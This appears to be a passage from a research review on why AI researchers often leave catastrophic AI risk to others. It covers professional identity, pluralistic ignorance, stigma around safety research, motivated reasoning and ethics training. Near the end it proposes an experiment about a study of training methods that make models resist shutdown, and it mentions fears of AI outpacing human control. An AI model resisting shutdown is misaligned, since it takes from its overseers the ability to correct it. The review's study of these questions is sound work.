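For this reason, a survey of AI researchers modelled on the one by Greene and colleagues would need to ask separately about misuse, accidents and loss of control, and ask people to explain their answers. The answers might differ a great deal between the three. Machine learning researchers constantly see models learn something other than what they wanted, so they may have more everyday experience of small failures than most biologists have of misuse. Many probably think of these failures as bugs to fix before the next deadline and have never connected them with catastrophe.

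## How do professional identity and colleagues shape what researchers consider?

Greene and colleagues found that most of the American biologists they surveyed felt some responsibility for considering misuse, yet the subject hardly ever came up at their lab meetings. People can accept a duty but neglect it at work if none of their colleagues treat it as part of the job. Machine learning researchers may do the same with catastrophic AI risk. Social scientists have studied such neglect among engineers and weapons designers for decades, but the evidence on AI comes mostly from interviews with about 55 people.

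### How a risk drops out of the job

Suppose a researcher works on making language models cheaper to train. Through her work she has learned optimisation and statistics, but little about politics or the history of industrial accidents. What she knows affects which questions she thinks are hers to answer. She would be embarrassed to get the cost savings wrong in a paper, but nobody at a conference will ask her whether cheaper training lets more people build dangerous systems. Her field also has customs about who is responsible for consequences. Reviewers blame her for mistakes in her code, but if somebody misuses a model, people will blame the user, the company or the regulator.

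She can now ignore catastrophic AI risk without denying it. If a survey asks her for a probability, she may sincerely answer 5%, but the number doesn't affect what she does. Explaining the arguments to her might not help much, because she could agree with all of them and conclude that someone else should look into it. She has also never chosen any specialists to trust, so she isn't deferring to them.

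If professional identity works like this, we would expect researchers to often say that the risk matters but is not their responsibility, and to become more likely to say so as they learn the profession.

### What engineering students stop thinking about

In *Trained to Disengage?* (2010), the sociologist Erin Cech studied how engineering students' concern for the public changes during their training. She analysed yearly surveys of 245 students who entered engineering programmes in 2003 at four American colleges: MIT, Smith, Olin and the University of Massachusetts at Amherst. The students rated how important three matters were to a successful career, from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important).

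| Importance to a successful career | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 |

Third-year students thought ethical responsibilities almost as important as they had when they arrived, but their interest in how technology affects people and how people use it had fallen much more. They still believed in the duty but had a narrower idea of what it involved, which is roughly what the account above would predict. This result may mean less than it seems, though, because the first-year ratings were so high that they had little room to rise, and students may also have come to value other parts of a successful career less.

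The students' personal values changed less. On a four-point scale that combined improving society, helping people in need, being active in the community and promoting racial understanding, the average fell from 2.90 in the first year to 2.72 in the fourth.

In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), Cech extended the analysis to 326 people and followed them until 18 months after graduation. According to UNC Charlotte's summary of the paper, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, those who took engineering jobs did not regain their interest in public welfare.

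Cech thinks engineering has a culture that treats public welfare as a side issue. Its members believe that real engineering work should leave out social and political concerns, that technical skills are separate from social ones and worth more, and that success reflects talent and effort. Public welfare then gets "defined out of engineering problems", a phrase Glessmer (2025) quotes from the paper. In *Engineering education may diminish concern for public welfare issues* (2013), a Rice University press release, Cech gives the example that engineering courses have little time to discuss whether to make a computer faster and more expensive or simpler and affordable to more people.

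The decline is better established than its cause. Cech followed only engineering students, so she can't rule out that most people in their early twenties become less idealistic. UMBC, a university in Maryland, quotes her as saying that the decline may just reflect the growing cynicism of young adults. She adds that this would still be a problem, since engineering education evidently does nothing to counteract it.

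Her best evidence that the programmes reduced students' concern is that those who saw less emphasis on ethics, policy and the humanities in their first year later lost more of it. But that emphasis, together with the students' gender and college, accounted for only about 4% to 6% of the variation in how much their views changed. Students who cared less to begin with may also have noticed less of what their teachers said about ethics.

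Students at the four colleges ended up with similar views, even though the colleges had very different missions and two had set out to teach engineering in a new way. Cech suspects that accreditation and the need to look respectable make all engineering programmes alike. Growing older would explain the similarity at least as well, because it happens at every college.

*Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System* (Wilson and Bowen, 2025) describes a plan to ask students at five California State campuses Cech's questions every year from autumn 2025. These students are less wealthy and less often white than Cech's, so the study could show whether the decline is general. But it will also survey only engineers, so it can't separate the effect of engineering education from that of age.

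### Occupations that supply an answer

Some occupations deal with an awkward question by teaching their members an answer. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson saw this among American nuclear weapons scientists. A former peace activist, he became interested in them after finding that he liked one he had debated, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). In 1987 he moved to Livermore, a California town with a weapons laboratory, where he went to church with the staff and joined their sports teams.

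In a 2008 interview with the physician and anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, he said he had expected the people working on nuclear weapons to be conservatives who feared communism. Many were Democrats, some had protested against the Vietnam War, and about three-quarters of those he interviewed were active Christians. They shared a belief that nobody would ever use the weapons. One told him that working on conventional weapons would be immoral, and that he felt more comfortable with nuclear weapons because they would never be used.

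This scientist clearly had a firm view, but he and his colleagues had gaps in their knowledge. Most people at the laboratories did not know that the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the United States to negotiate an end to the arms race. When one well-educated warhead designer flatly denied it, Gusterson posted him a photocopy of the treaty.

The work left little room for such questions. Designers competed for a place on the testing schedule and might work 80 hours a week in the last weeks before a test. According to Gusterson's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, published by the Institute for Advanced Study, the tests also trained newcomers and determined how designers ranked. In the late 1980s the Livermore laboratory insisted that it could not vouch for ageing weapons without testing them, and only one of its scientists, Ray Kidder, disagreed in public. Testing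 ended in 1992, and within a decade the staff agreed that they could do without it. The generous budget for the replacement programme probably helped, but a consensus that can reverse so quickly is weak evidence that each member reached it independently.

It is less clear how much the scientists thought about ethics in private. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, reproduces passages from Gusterson's book that quote two critics. One, an administrator who quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement, believed most employees had never given much thought to the morality of their work. The other said weapons scientists never discussed the ethics of what they did. But people can think about ethics without discussing it, and the man who preferred nuclear weapons to conventional ones had obviously thought about it.

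In the petroleum industry, people with the same professional background reached opposite conclusions about climate change. Lefsrud and Meyer (2012), in *Science or Science Fiction?*, analysed what 1,077 professional engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, a Canadian province that depends heavily on oil, wrote about it. They found five positions. About 36% of respondents blamed people for climate change and supported the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that limited emissions at the time. About 24% thought the changes were mostly natural.

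Another 17%, whom Lefsrud and Meyer call fatalists, most resemble the AI researchers with no firm view. They thought people and nature were both responsible and the risk was fairly small, and they doubted that anyone could understand such a complicated system well enough to act. These percentages describe the members who chose to answer and may not hold for the whole profession.

Some respondents used their training to present themselves as experts on climate and to dismiss people who disagreed, including other engineers, according to the University of Alberta's *Survey reveals fault lines in climate change debate* (2013). So professional identity may affect how entitled people feel to their conclusions, but it does not dictate what they conclude. The same is true in AI, where Yampolskiy and LeCun both speak as computer scientists and reach opposite conclusions.

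Neither case matches machine learning exactly. Weapons scientists knew from their first day that their product could kill millions, so they needed a way to justify their work, while a researcher who improves image recognition can go years without needing one. Staff at an AI company may be closer to the weapons scientists, and they could pick up a ready justification in the same way, for example that careful people should build powerful AI before careless people do.

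### Whose job do AI researchers think it is?

The most direct evidence on AI comes from *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022), which is based on interviews with 15 researchers and technologists about catastrophic risks from new technology and how to govern them. About half worked on AI and half on biotechnology, most were senior, and four-fifths worked in the United States. Nathan and Hyams first submitted the paper in January 2021, so the interviews almost certainly took place before ChatGPT's release.

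Many of the interviewees had what Nathan and Hyams call an "engineering mindset", an overriding interest in understanding and building things. One senior AI researcher would have preferred never to have to think about policy, which he found "boring and distressing". Another said that people like him were curious about what thinking is and didn't care much about applications. An epidemiologist recognised that governance was important but left it to people with a passion for it. None of them denied that the risks existed, but they treated an interest in governance as a matter of taste.

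One computer scientist said that people developing very capable AI know someone will have to create institutions to control it, but think "it's somebody else's job". This is almost exactly the attitude we would expect if professional identity shapes what researchers consider, though it is his account of his colleagues' thinking.

Nathan and Hyams suggest that researchers are drawn to technical questions more than they are avoiding political ones, because research rewards curiosity quickly. An experiment works or it doesn't, while someone who spends a year on policy may never learn whether it helped. Career incentives also favour technical work, as they do in biology, and several interviewees noted that technical work pays best.

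This affects catastrophic risk more than ordinary ethical problems. People tend to dismiss catastrophic risk or leave it to a few obsessives because it combines a low probability with enormous harm. Nathan and Hyams also found that the usual frameworks for responsible research rarely cover it. A researcher may therefore attend every session on biased data and think she has dealt with the ethics of her field.

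Some interviewees had detailed opinions on governance, but often about a neighbouring field. One, who knew the rules that companies had developed for screening orders of synthetic DNA, was amazed that people who design new proteins had nothing similar. This is a problem because the people who develop a technology are best able to steer it early on. By the time outsiders become alarmed, it may be too widespread to change.

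Two other interview studies found that AI practitioners assigned some responsibility to others. In 2020, Will Orr and Jenny Davis published interviews with 21 practitioners in Australia, who accepted some responsibility but thought it was limited. They saw themselves as between the powerful organisations that set the terms of their work and the users who would do what they liked with the product. They also assigned part of the responsibility to AI systems, which may change in ways their makers don't control.

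David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for a study published in 2023, and many did not think the questions in responsible AI guidelines were theirs to answer. Widder and Nafus connect this with how people build software. An engineer typically writes one component, others combine it with components from elsewhere, and someone she has never met sells the result. She often doesn't know what her component will be part of, so she can truthfully say that she is in no position to judge its effects.

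That excuse is much stronger for some engineers than for others. Someone who writes a small software library can't foresee every use of it, but a team that trains a very capable model knows a lot about what the model can do.

In the London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, two-thirds of respondents would hold creators responsible for what their systems do, which appears to contradict these interviews. Yet nearly 25% mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use when naming their greatest worry, and these are all things users do. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence here of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for research and society answers for how people use it.

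The evidence for such a division is weak. Someone can worry about what users do and still hold developers responsible for what they build. Researchers also named many problems with the technology and its makers. Hype, poor performance, opaque models, training data, profit motives and concentrated power add up to about 21% of answers, not far below the figure of about 27% for the four kinds of use, if overlaps count twice in both totals.

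A bigger problem is that a researcher can agree that "the people who create AI systems" are responsible without counting herself among them. A doctoral student who publishes a training method may think the phrase means OpenAI. We would have learned more about professional identity if the survey had included a question about whether respondents held themselves responsible.

The survey seems to count against the idea that AI researchers worry less about catastrophe because they think the technology is coming anyway, an excuse biologists often give for dangerous research. Of the AI researchers who answered, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI with broad human-level abilities, is inevitable. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed, even though those who agreed were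 also keener to develop the technology quickly.

The interviews show that some people in AI define their job so that catastrophe falls outside it. We don't know how many do, because none of the three studies used a random sample. Nobody seems to have followed machine learning students for years as Cech followed engineers, so we can only infer that people learn this attitude along with the occupation. The effect may well be weaker in machine learning, which has no licence or standard degree and attracts physicists, mathematicians and self-taught people. But those newcomers also join a field with no agreed statement of what they owe the public.

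### When everyone waits for someone else to mention it

Colleagues may not discuss a subject even when many of them care about it. In a research group of ten, six people might privately worry about catastrophic AI risk, and each would raise it at lunch if she thought three others shared her worry. Nobody has mentioned it, so each assumes she is nearly alone and says nothing, and her silence misleads the other five. This pattern, called pluralistic ignorance, can last for years without anyone trying to suppress the subject.

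The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published the best-known studies of it in 1993. They asked Princeton students how comfortable they felt with the amount of drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On average, students rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student, which can't be true of the group as a whole. Some may have wanted to look sensible, but the mistake also seemed to have consequences. Over one term, men's own attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, though women's did not.

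A later experiment by Christine Schroeder and Prentice is stronger evidence. They randomly assigned new students to discuss either this misperception or how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Some months later, students who had discussed the misperception reported drinking less than the others.

Finding pluralistic ignorance among AI researchers requires knowing both what they think and what they believe their colleagues think. Michael and colleagues asked about both in their 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers. About 17% of respondents agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average they expected nearly half of their colleagues to agree. They also underestimated how many of their colleagues valued insights from linguistics and other disciplines.

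So researchers in at least one part of AI can badly misjudge what their own field believes, probably because enthusiasts for large models were more prominent than everyone else and people assumed their views were the most common. But the mismatches that Michael and colleagues emphasise concern research methods and values, so they don't show whether researchers also misjudge each other's worry about catastrophe, or in which direction. Many famous scientists now warn of disaster, so a sceptic who keeps quiet could wrongly think she is alone just as easily as a worried researcher could.

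Nathan and Hyams found what looks like pluralistic ignorance about risk. Their interviewees tended to describe themselves as exceptions in a field where others had no view. One microbiologist was sure that most scientists have no opinion on policy, and an AI researcher thought that most people doing technical work would oppose any governance of it. If many scientists see themselves as exceptions, some of them must be wrong about their colleagues. But these interviewees may have been right, since people who agree to an interview on catastrophic risk probably care about it more than most. Nathan and Hyams mention both possibilities and sensibly don't choose between them.

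Researchers also have a reason to keep quiet about their worries. More than half of those asked in AI Impacts' 2023 survey attributed people's concerns about AI largely to misunderstanding. They were not judging worried colleagues in particular, but if half the people in a seminar think worry is a sign of ignorance, a junior researcher who admits to being worried risks seeming not to understand her own subject.

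Fear of losing respect also affects engineers who face ethical problems at work. In *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape*, Cech, Finelli and colleagues (2022) compared engineers who remembered training on public welfare with those who did not. Those who did not remember any were more likely to call an ethical dilemma irrelevant to their work and to think that colleagues might respect them less for reporting it.

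Silence among colleagues can't directly explain why so few AI researchers claim to have their own views, because they answer surveys in private, where they could admit to a strong opinion without consequence. If silence matters, it is probably because people work out what they think by arguing with others, so a worry that nobody questions can stay vague for a whole career.

### Stigma, and a field that kept to itself

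AI researchers had some reason to distrust grand claims about their field. Funders cut support for AI in the mid-1970s, and again around the end of the 1980s, after researchers had promised far more than they could deliver. For a long time afterwards, researchers who wanted to be taken seriously talked about speech recognition or statistics and avoided the subject of thinking machines. Warnings that AI might take over the world sounded like more overselling.

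David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compares their reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. One AI researcher whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed found the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute very interesting, but noted that most of its staff were not AI researchers and that only a small minority took the arguments about misaligned AI seriously.

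These are the impressions of three well-informed people, two of whom are sympathetic to safety research. Their accounts establish that the stigma existed in some places, but not how much of researchers' silence it explains or how many researchers had looked at the arguments and found them weak.

Transformer, an online publication about AI, puts part of the blame on the safety community, which built its own training programmes, funders and places to publish. Its members often post their results on LessWrong, a web forum, without submitting them to a conference. According to Krueger, the forum has also hosted poorly supported claims that make established researchers think its users are confident and ignorant. Language processing researchers complain that newcomers from the safety community keep rediscovering methods the field already has.

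When Krueger asked some safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. Safety researchers could still argue that academia shut them out first, but none of these reasons involves rejection. Their absence from those venues also helps explain why so few of Field's respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, since a researcher who reads only conference papers would seldom have come across it.

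Safety researchers also had good reasons to keep apart. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in AI. A small group that believes it has only a few years will not want to spend them persuading reviewers. Still, a community whose members work, live and socialise together can develop its own pluralistic ignorance, in which people who doubt that disaster is close keep their doubts to themselves. Transformer's main funder also pays for much of the safety field, so the article at least goes against its publisher's interest.

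Academics' suspicion of alignment and outsiders' unfamiliarity with academic writing probably reinforced each other. Academics who heard about alignment mainly from outsiders had little reason to take it seriously, and their suspicion discouraged outsiders from learning how academics write. It is hard to say which came first, and the evidence consists of recollections.

Stigma was fading by the end of 2025. Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, had grown about twentyfold in three years. This will probably lead some researchers in the rest of the field to think harder about catastrophe. But a large and respectable safety profession could also lead researchers to think about it less, because they can leave it to colleagues whose job it is. When hardly anyone worked on the risk,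 a researcher who left it to others might have noticed how few there were.

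## Does self-interest bias researchers' judgement of the risk?

Many AI researchers would lose something if catastrophic AI risk turned out to be large. New rules could slow their projects, shares in their companies could fall, and those who are proud of their life's work might regret it. Some critics think these stakes bias researchers' judgement. Self-interest does bias people's judgement, including that of professionals, but comparisons between company researchers and academics show no clear sign of this bias in their views about AI.

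### How people reach the conclusion they want

In motivated reasoning, the conclusion a person wants shapes how she judges the evidence. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argued that this has limits, because people also want to be objective. They accept the conclusion they want only if they can find a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. But their search for that case is biased, because they remember facts and rules that support the conclusion more readily than those that count against it, and don't notice that they are doing so.

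In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published an experiment in which students dipped a strip of paper in their saliva to test for an enzyme. Some had learned beforehand that an unchanged strip meant good health, and others that it meant a higher risk of disease. The strip was ordinary paper, so it never changed. Students for whom this was bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test. In another experiment by the pair, participants turned over cards with information about a student until they could judge his intelligence. According to a description quoted by Decision Science News, those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards.

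An AI researcher could do the same without being dishonest. She might accept a reassuring paper after reading only the abstract, but read a worrying one line by line and find that its sample was too small. Her criticism could be correct, but she would still be biased if she never checked the sample in the reassuring paper.

This kind of bias is hard to prove, because people with different interests often start with different beliefs. In a 1965 study that Kunda cites, smokers found an official report on the dangers of smoking less convincing than non-smokers did, but the smokers may already have thought smoking was fairly safe. Kunda tried to avoid this problem by giving people an article that claimed caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, though they had presumably heard the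 same things about caffeine. The difference among women disappeared when the article described the danger as less serious.

Careful thought doesn't remove the bias. In a later experiment by Kunda and a colleague, participants with a reason to dislike a study's conclusion saw fewer strengths in its methods, but still rated the better parts of the study above the worse ones. An AI researcher's training may therefore not protect her, and could even help her find faults in evidence she dislikes. Kunda also describes experiments in which people made several common errors less often when they expected to justify their judgements to others, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence.

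Motivated reasoning differs from lying because the person believes her conclusion, and from ignorance because more information may not change her mind. Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off their own moral standards so that they can do harm without feeling guilty. They may tell themselves that the harm serves a good cause, that they were only following orders, or that the victims deserved it. A researcher who decides that the evidence for catastrophe is weak because she wants it to be weak is engaged in motivated reasoning, while one who accepts that her work is dangerous but tells herself that her manager is responsible for it is morally disengaged. The two overlap when people play down the harm itself, which Bandura also counts as disengagement.

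### Professionals with something at stake

Students with paper strips are very different from experts judging evidence in their own field. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein ran a closer experiment, in which participants played the two sides in a lawsuit over a road accident. They all read the same documents and could earn money by accurately predicting what a judge would award, but those playing the injured side still predicted higher awards than their opponents. When participants learned which side they were on before reading the documents, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. This suggests that their interests affected how they read the evidence.

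Real negotiators behaved similarly. Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable with their own. The districts the unions listed had higher average salaries than those the school boards listed.

Medicine has the most data on whether self-interest biases experts. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who had funded them. Manufacturer-funded studies were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

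Biased interpretation may explain only part of this. A company can test its drug against a weak competitor or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and even a fair-minded scientist would then report good results. The review's finding that conclusions matched results less often in industry-funded studies is a better sign of biased interpretation.

### The charge against AI researchers

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) accuses many AI researchers of an obvious conflict of interest. Their careers, funding, prestige and stock options depend on AI development continuing unobstructed, so he thinks they find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe.

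He also compares the AI industry with tobacco and oil companies. He adds that the oil companies knew better, so the comparison confuses motivated reasoning with lying. But pay is only part of his explanation of scepticism. He lists ignorance of the literature and exposure to weak arguments as other causes, and describes the sceptics as smart and ethical.

Yampolskiy offers one piece of direct evidence. Senior researchers were worried that a paper on deliberately malicious AI might affect the field's development and funding, so they contacted the people who wrote it. This shows that some researchers had a motive to discourage discussion of the risk, but they could still have judged it accurately.

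In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article based on his book, Russell also accuses well-known researchers of denial, but he doesn't mention their pay. His main example is a report in which leading AI researchers said that a race of superhuman robots was probably not possible. He suspects that they wrote this out of "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against perceived attacks, and finds it odd to defend a field by predicting that it will fail. This example counts against a financial motive, because someone who wanted investors' money would be unlikely to tell them that the technology can't succeed.

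Some of the arguments Russell has heard are also too weak to fit Kunda's theory well. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. Someone searching hard for a case to convince a neutral observer would probably find a better one. It is more likely that people who use the calculator argument have hardly thought about the question, though a weak argument may be enough if nobody objects.

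Yoshua Bengio, one of the most influential AI researchers, has described his own change of mind. In his 2023 blog post *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he asks why generally rational colleagues who share humanist values disagree so strongly about the risk. He also writes that for most of his career he did not think about how others could misuse his results, because they seemed so far from human abilities and the work was only academic. He now calls this short-sighted. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a TIME profile published after ChatGPT's release, he says it is psychologically hard to realise that work he had expected to benefit humanity may be catastrophic.

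Bengio worked at a university, so if self-interest delayed him, it was probably more a wish to think well of his work than a wish for money. But the remoteness of the danger could explain the delay on its own, and he can't be sure from memory which it was. His account does suggest how a motive could leave a researcher with no view at all, since she could avoid the question instead of finding reasons for a reassuring answer. Kunda says little about this in her review, because she left out most research on what information people choose to look at.

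### Do company researchers worry less?

If self-interest makes researchers play down the risk, company researchers should worry less than academics, because they tend to earn more and often own shares.

An employee who owns shares in an AI company benefits if people believe that AI will become very powerful, because this raises the company's value, and also if they believe that the company can keep it under control. Self-interest should therefore raise her estimate of how capable AI will become and lower her estimate of how dangerous it would be at any given level of capability. The two biases could cancel out in her answer to a survey question about risk that doesn't specify how capable AI becomes.

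In the London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as we would expect if self-interest biased their judgement. But they were no less likely to name existential risk as their greatest worry. Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the answers, reports in the post *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% gave this answer in both industry and academia. At most 23% of respondents worked at firms, so no more than about 30 people there gave this answer, and the survey could easily have missed a difference of a percentage point between the two groups.

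Some other answers are harder to reconcile with self-interest. Hype helps AI companies raise money, yet 7% of researchers at firms named it as their greatest worry, compared with 4% of those elsewhere. In industry, 43% thought companies should need creators' explicit permission to train models on their work, only slightly below the 47% of academics who thought so. Such a rule would be expensive for many employers. On the other hand, almost nobody at a firm named environmental damage, compared with 2% of researchers at universities and research organisations.

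The averages below show how strongly Field's respondents agreed with six of the statements before reading their assigned text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Academics | Industry | More concerned group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | Academics |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | Academics |
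| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | Academics |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 3.18 | 2.93 | Industry |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | Industry |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | Industry |

Industry respondents were slightly more likely to think the risks are overstated, but they were the more concerned group on half of these statements. They were less inclined to call safety work a waste of time, though their employers would pay for delays. None of the gaps means much, because the averages suggest only 14 people in industry answered. The gap on whether risks are overstated would have vanished if four of them had each answered one point lower.

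"Industry" is also a broad category in both surveys. It can include a bank employee who builds fraud detectors and has no stake in regulation of the most capable models. A better test would compare researchers at the companies that train those models with all other researchers.

### Inside the leading companies

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, including seven who worked at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. They asked about AI systems that automate AI research, and about an "intelligence explosion", in which each AI system builds a better one, faster each time.

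Twenty of the 25 participants called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, participants said it would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, and more often saw major obstacles to automating research. All the company researchers said they regularly discussed these scenarios at work, and one was impressed that the company's leaders raised the dangers. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem. Another said that academics who bring it up risk looking like crackpots.

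This is nearly the opposite of what the charge predicts, but it has several possible explanations. Company researchers may know more. One participant said that people inside the companies had seen how fast AI improved and how often the arguments against further progress turned out to be wrong. Participants also said that strong believers tend to leave universities for these companies. The more sceptical participants pointed out that the companies depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what AI will do. An employee who expects explosive growth may therefore also be engaging in motivated reasoning.

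The figure of 20 out of 25 doesn't show how common this concern is across the field, because of how Field and colleagues recruited participants. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part. Seven had written papers found by searching for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight came from conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. The other ten came through participants' recommendations or contacts from MATS, the training programme for safety researchers. Someone who had never considered the subject was unlikely to be invited and had little reason to accept.

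Recruitment could also have affected the comparison between companies and universities. If more of the company researchers came through safety contacts, and more of the academics through searches that also looked for critics, some of the gap would reflect how the interviewers found them. Field and colleagues tried to include dissenters, however, and asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

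Concern within the companies extends beyond these interviewees. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. So a company salary evidently doesn't stop people from seeing the risk. Employees could still accept that AI is dangerous but overrate their own employer's ability to handle it, a subtler bias that none of these studies measured.

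### Do people who warn about AI have a motive too?

People who warn about AI have interests of their own. A safety researcher's job depends on funders taking the risk seriously. Newspapers are more likely to quote someone who predicts disaster than someone who expects things to turn out fine. A company can make its product sound powerful by calling it dangerous.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes sceptics' accusation that people warn publicly about AI to win the technological race or increase sales. Their main target is Elon Musk, who warns about AI and also develops it. The survey replies that, two years before anyone made this accusation, Musk gave $10 million to help keep AI beneficial. This reply is weak because a donation can be both sincere and good publicity. But the accusation is also a weak general explanation of the warnings, since most people who worry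 about AI don't own an AI company.

Funding is a more serious concern, because it could affect even a scrupulous researcher. According to Longterm Wiki's *Stuart Russell*, Russell founded his research centre at Berkeley in 2016 with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. The centre would presumably find it harder to raise money if he decided that the risk was negligible. This isn't evidence that money changed his views, since funders tend to choose people who already share their concerns. But if funders prefer worried researchers, the field will produce more research by worried people, even if none of them is biased.

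Kunda's theory applies to safety researchers as much as to anyone else. They might accept a flimsy experiment in which a model misbehaves and pick apart one in which it behaves well. Money can't explain where the worry came from, though. Russell points out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised concerns about intelligent machines, decades before anyone could make a career of AI safety.

A motive for holding a belief makes someone's opinion weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. People often have good reasons for believing what they would like to believe.

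For example, suppose the risk is equally likely to be small or large, and an unbiased expert would call it small 90% of the time if it is small and 30% of the time if it is large. If she calls it small, the chance that it is small rises from 50% to 75%. Now suppose a biased expert would call it small 90% of the time if it is small and 80% of the time if it is large. If he calls it small, the chance rises only to 53%. His opinion is only very weak evidence for his conclusion, but it is not evidence against it, and any arguments he gives still need an answer.

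### An experiment that could detect the bias

Surveys can't establish whether self-interest biases researchers' judgement of the risk, because company researchers and academics differ in more than what they stand to gain or lose. An experiment would have to give similar researchers different stakes at random, as Babcock and Loewenstein did when they assigned people to opposite sides of a mock lawsuit.

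Researchers could read a study on whether a certain training method makes models resist shutdown. Half of them, chosen at random, would learn that a regulator will use the study to decide whether to restrict the kind of research they do. The other half would learn that the decision is about an unrelated kind of research. Everyone would then rate the study's methods and list its strengths and weaknesses. The two groups would have the same prior beliefs on average, so those beliefs could not explain a difference in how they judged the study.

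The researchers who find more faults might just be reading more carefully, a problem Kunda raises with some of the experiments she reviews. To rule this out, half of each group should read a version of the study with identical methods but the opposite result, that the training method is safe. Careful readers would find more faults in both versions, while biased readers would do so only when the result threatened their own research.

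About 100 people in each of the four groups should be enough to detect a moderate bias. The same experiment could test the accusation against safety researchers if a funder's decision replaced the regulator's, so that a reassuring result would threaten their grants. The main difficulty is that the regulator and the funder would be imaginary, so the experimenters would have to either deceive participants and tell them afterwards, or ask them to imagine the situation, which would probably give them a weaker motive.

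Nobody appears to have run this experiment on AI researchers, but there is some evidence on how to reduce the bias. In another of Babcock and Loewenstein's experiments, participants who read about the bias and then listed the weaknesses in their own case were much more likely to settle. AI researchers could similarly write down the best evidence against their own view of the risk before they read a new study.

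## Do ethics training and codes of conduct change what scientists do?

Universities and scientific societies typically use research ethics courses and codes of conduct to get researchers to think about harm. Courses usually raise scores on ethics tests, and discussions inside a laboratory seem to improve how colleagues talk about ethics. There is much less evidence that courses or discussions change what research people do, partly because few studies have tested this. Codes appear to have the smallest effect, at least when people only have to read them.

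### From knowing a term to changing a project

After a course on catastrophic AI risk, a machine learning researcher might know what instrumental convergence means. She might state in a survey that researchers should take the risk seriously, or raise the risk when her group plans its next project. She might also change a decision, for example by testing a model for dangerous abilities before she releases it.

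A researcher's response to a risk can be placed on a rough scale that runs from knowledge to stated attitude, discussion and changed decisions. A course that improves only her knowledge and stated attitude hasn't made her engage with the risk. People can also skip steps, since a researcher whose employer requires a safety test will run it whatever she thinks.

Most evaluations stay near the bottom of the scale because a quiz is easy to give. Testing whether a course changed a researcher's decisions requires following her for months and estimating what she would have done without it. Some of the American life scientists surveyed in 2007 had changed their work over fears of misuse without any experimenter prompting them, so a count of changed decisions is weak evidence that a course worked unless there is a comparison group.

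### What courses improve

Courses in research ethics mostly cover topics such as authorship, the treatment of people and animals in experiments, and the care of data. *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2022) combined 75 results from 30 studies of such courses, leaving out studies that only asked students how much they felt they had learned.

| What the study measured | Average effect | Number of results |
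|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 28 |
| Attitude | 0.46 | 6 |
| Noticing ethical problems | 0.42 | 13 |
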